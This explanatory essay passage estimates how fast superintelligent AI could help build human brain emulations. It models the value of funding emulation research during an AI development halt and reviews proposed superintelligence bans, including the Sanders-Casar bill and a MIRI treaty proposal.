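| Stage | Time | Why AI can't skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the update rules | 3 to 12 months | Researchers need at least one batch of real neurons to check the rules |
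| Test the method on a mouse | 2 to 4 months | Each attempt requires a new scan and a comparison with living mice |
| Scan and emulate a human | 2 to 4 months | Preparation and imaging take weeks even with unlimited equipment |

The shortest times add up to seven months and the longest to 20. The estimate's best case is about six months, which would require some overlap and no failures, and its more realistic figure is over a year.

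The stages can't overlap much, because each depends on the one before. If the human scan missed a molecule that turned out to matter, researchers couldn't go back and look for it.

Two to four months looks short for the human scan. Finishing in that time would take 48,000 to 96,000 microscopes, with parts costing $2.4 billion to $9.6 billion. That roughly fits the estimate's budget of about $10 billion, but factories would have to start building the microscopes before the mouse trial had shown what the scan had to record.

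The mouse trial could also take longer, because faulty learning can take a long time to show. At five times normal speed, an emulated mouse would need ten weeks to live through one year. If it became forgetful in the eighth month, researchers would have to correct the rules and start again. Cautious researchers might then repeat the process with monkeys.

People who expect more from superintelligence might reply that it would find a way to scan a living brain. To do so, it would have to get a sensor close to nearly every one of 170 trillion synapses. That is harder than carrying the data out without damaging the brain, because reading out 2 petabytes in a month takes only about 6 gigabits a second, which one optical fiber can carry. Eth's proposed nanoscale probes might get close enough to the synapses, but a superintelligence would still have to build them and test them in living animals.

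Schons expects AI to help less, because emulation has so many interdependent steps that even rare failures would add up. If each of 20 steps had a one-in-four chance of failing on every attempt, and each failure cost three weeks, failures would add about 20 weeks on average. The estimate also assumes superintelligent help. An AGI that only matched human professionals would probably need longer, particularly to work out the update rules.

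### What would emulations be for?

Few employers would have a use for an emulation once superintelligent AI exists. A leading AI model can already write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents. An emulation that cost $40,000 an hour would need several hours to write one, so its memo would cost roughly a million times as much. The emulation would also be less capable than the AI that had helped to build it.

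Even after superintelligent AI arrives, emulation could preserve particular people. A dying woman might want to continue as an emulation, and her family wouldn't accept a cleverer AI as a substitute. But if brain preservation works, emulation isn't urgent, because a well-preserved brain could be scanned ten years later. The urgent task would be to preserve people's brains well when they die, which doesn't require AI or a working emulation.

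Emulations might also supply human judgement on decisions that people refuse to leave to AI, such as how to divide the wealth AI produces. But living people could make those decisions with advice from AI, and voters would probably trust an elected official more than a copy of one. An emulation would have an advantage only if living people had too little time, or if one trusted person had to make many decisions at once.

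### A halt after AGI

Emulations would be more likely to be useful if governments halted AI development after AGI but before superintelligence. Existing AI could help build them without getting further ahead of them. If the halt lasted long enough, emulated researchers could then use it to work out how to make stronger AI safe.

A simple model gives the value of having emulations ready sooner. Suppose that the halt has a constant monthly risk $h$ of failing, so the chance that it lasts $t$ months is $e^{-ht}$, where $e \approx 2.718$ is the base of natural logarithms. Emulations take $T$ months to build, and earlier funding would make them available $\Delta$ months sooner. The funding changes the outcome only if the halt fails between the earlier date and the later one. The probability of that is

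$$e^{-h(T-\Delta)}-e^{-hT}=e^{-hT}\left(e^{h\Delta}-1\right)\approx h\Delta\,e^{-hT},$$

as long as $h\Delta$ is small. To find the risk at which earlier funding helps most, set the derivative to zero:

$$\frac{d}{dh}\left(h\Delta\,e^{-hT}\right)=\Delta\,e^{-hT}(1-hT)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad h=\frac{1}{T}.$$

The greatest possible benefit is therefore $\Delta/(eT)$. If emulations take 12 months and the funding saves 0.3 months (about nine days), this is about 0.9 percent.

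| Average length of the halt | Chance it lasts 12 months | Chance that the nine days matter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.9% |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.4% |
| 20 years | 95% | 0.1% |

A very fragile halt would usually fail before emulations were ready, and a very durable one would usually last until they were ready even without the extra funding.

The model counts the first working emulation as a success, but emulated researchers would still need time to do their work. If that work took four years, the halt would have to last 60 months, and the maximum benefit of the same nine days would fall to about 0.2 percent.

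The risk of failure probably wouldn't be constant either. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. An agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. These time limits work more like deadlines than a constant risk, and a one-year emulation project would miss a six-month deadline by about six months, far more than nine days.

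Governments might maintain the halt longer if they expected emulations to offer a safe way out. But a government might abandon the halt if it feared that a rival would use emulations to get ahead.

The calculation also changes if the halt begins before AGI. Emulation would then take decades, but researchers couldn't count on a future AI to redo their early work quickly. If the project took 20 years and early funding saved one year, the benefit would be at most 1.8 percent, twice that in the first example.

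### Proposed halts and bans

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a halt of this earlier kind. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI development, possibly for decades, before AI could automate AI research. It would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and monitor those above $10^{22}$. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility.

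These limits would affect emulations even if nobody wrote them with emulations in mind. An emulation that needs about 20,000 chips could run only in a monitored facility. It would also learn as it ran, and if inspectors counted that learning as training, a detailed emulation would pass the upper limit in about five weeks.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules. The pause would cover systems trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

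It isn't clear whether the bill would cover emulations or living neural tissue. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, mentions neither. It defines superintelligence as an AI system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. If a court considered an emulation an AI system, an accurate copy of an ordinary person might meet this definition. But Stan says the bill, as introduced, covers systems that beat human performance, and a copy of an ordinary person running at normal speed wouldn't do that.

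The bill would also ban systems with traits that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six such traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the ability to deceive humans and the ability to modify one's own functions. An emulated person could lie, and a court might count learning as self-modification, whether in an emulation or in a dish of neurons. Sanders and Casar would also have the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which might mean killing a person if that included an emulation.

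Reason argues that the bill would outlaw today's leading AI, because its sponsors say current models can already automate research. If so, the bill would also take away the AI tools that could make emulation fast.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. The same week, President Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. In November, Casar called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it.

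A temporary halt has broader support than a permanent ban. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban by one country but thinks a pause of several years might be necessary. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release for a separate bill, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying he would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said something similar about slowing down. A draft of that bill (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) quotes a call by AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

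Lawmakers who wanted emulation to continue during a halt would need to write an exemption for it. They could allow scanning, tracing software and accurate copies that run at about human speed. But if they also exempted enhanced or distilled emulations, they might allow a route to the superintelligence that the halt was meant to prevent.

### Pay now or wait?

The 2026 estimate mostly favors waiting, because a later AI could quickly redo most of what researchers achieve now. By that estimate, an extra $100 million would gain a few days, whether AGI is near or far.

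| Time until AGI | Time that all earlier emulation work would save | Share from the extra $100 million | Time saved by the extra money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.5 months | 50% | 0.25 months |
| 5 years | 1 month | 30% | 0.3 months |
| 10 years | 2 months | 15% | 0.3 months |
| 20 years | 3 months | 3% | 0.1 months |

The estimate then gives a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful for safety in principle and, if so, a 10 percent chance that the world could agree on a halt. It lowers the 0.9 percent from the model to 0.3 percent, because the halt is unlikely to have the ideal length. Finally, it assumes that having emulations in time would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points:

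$$0.1\times0.1\times0.003\times0.1=3\times10^{-6}.$$

Spending $100 million would reduce the risk by three in a million. Spending $10 million would achieve half as much. Spending $1 billion would achieve less than twice as much, because the field is very small and new staff need many years of training, so it couldn't use the money quickly.

If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, reducing its probability by three in a million would prevent 24,000 deaths in expectation, at about $4,000 each. According to the estimate, $100 million would nonetheless probably be a poor investment compared with other ways of reducing such risks, though $10 million might be worthwhile. All the inputs are guesses. If emulations had a 30 percent chance of being useful and a halt had a 30 percent chance of happening, the benefit would be nine times as large.

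The best reply is that a halt might begin before AGI. In that case, no superintelligence would redo the early work, and a trained workforce could save years. Anyone who thinks a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose has a real chance should therefore place a higher value on emulation research than the estimate implies.

Another reply is that even a superintelligence couldn't speed up some of the preparation. A mouse lives for about two years, longer than the whole accelerated schedule. If researchers recorded some mice throughout their lives now, a later project could check its emulations against those records without waiting for new mice to grow old. But today's researchers might record the wrong things, just as a complete wiring map of a mouse brain might lack a molecule that the update rules depend on.

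These replies support grants of perhaps tens of millions of dollars for training, animal studies and better preservation. The case for preservation is strongest, because it could help people who die before emulation arrives, whichever technology comes first. Buying thousands of microscopes now would probably waste money, since researchers don't yet know which molecules they need to see.
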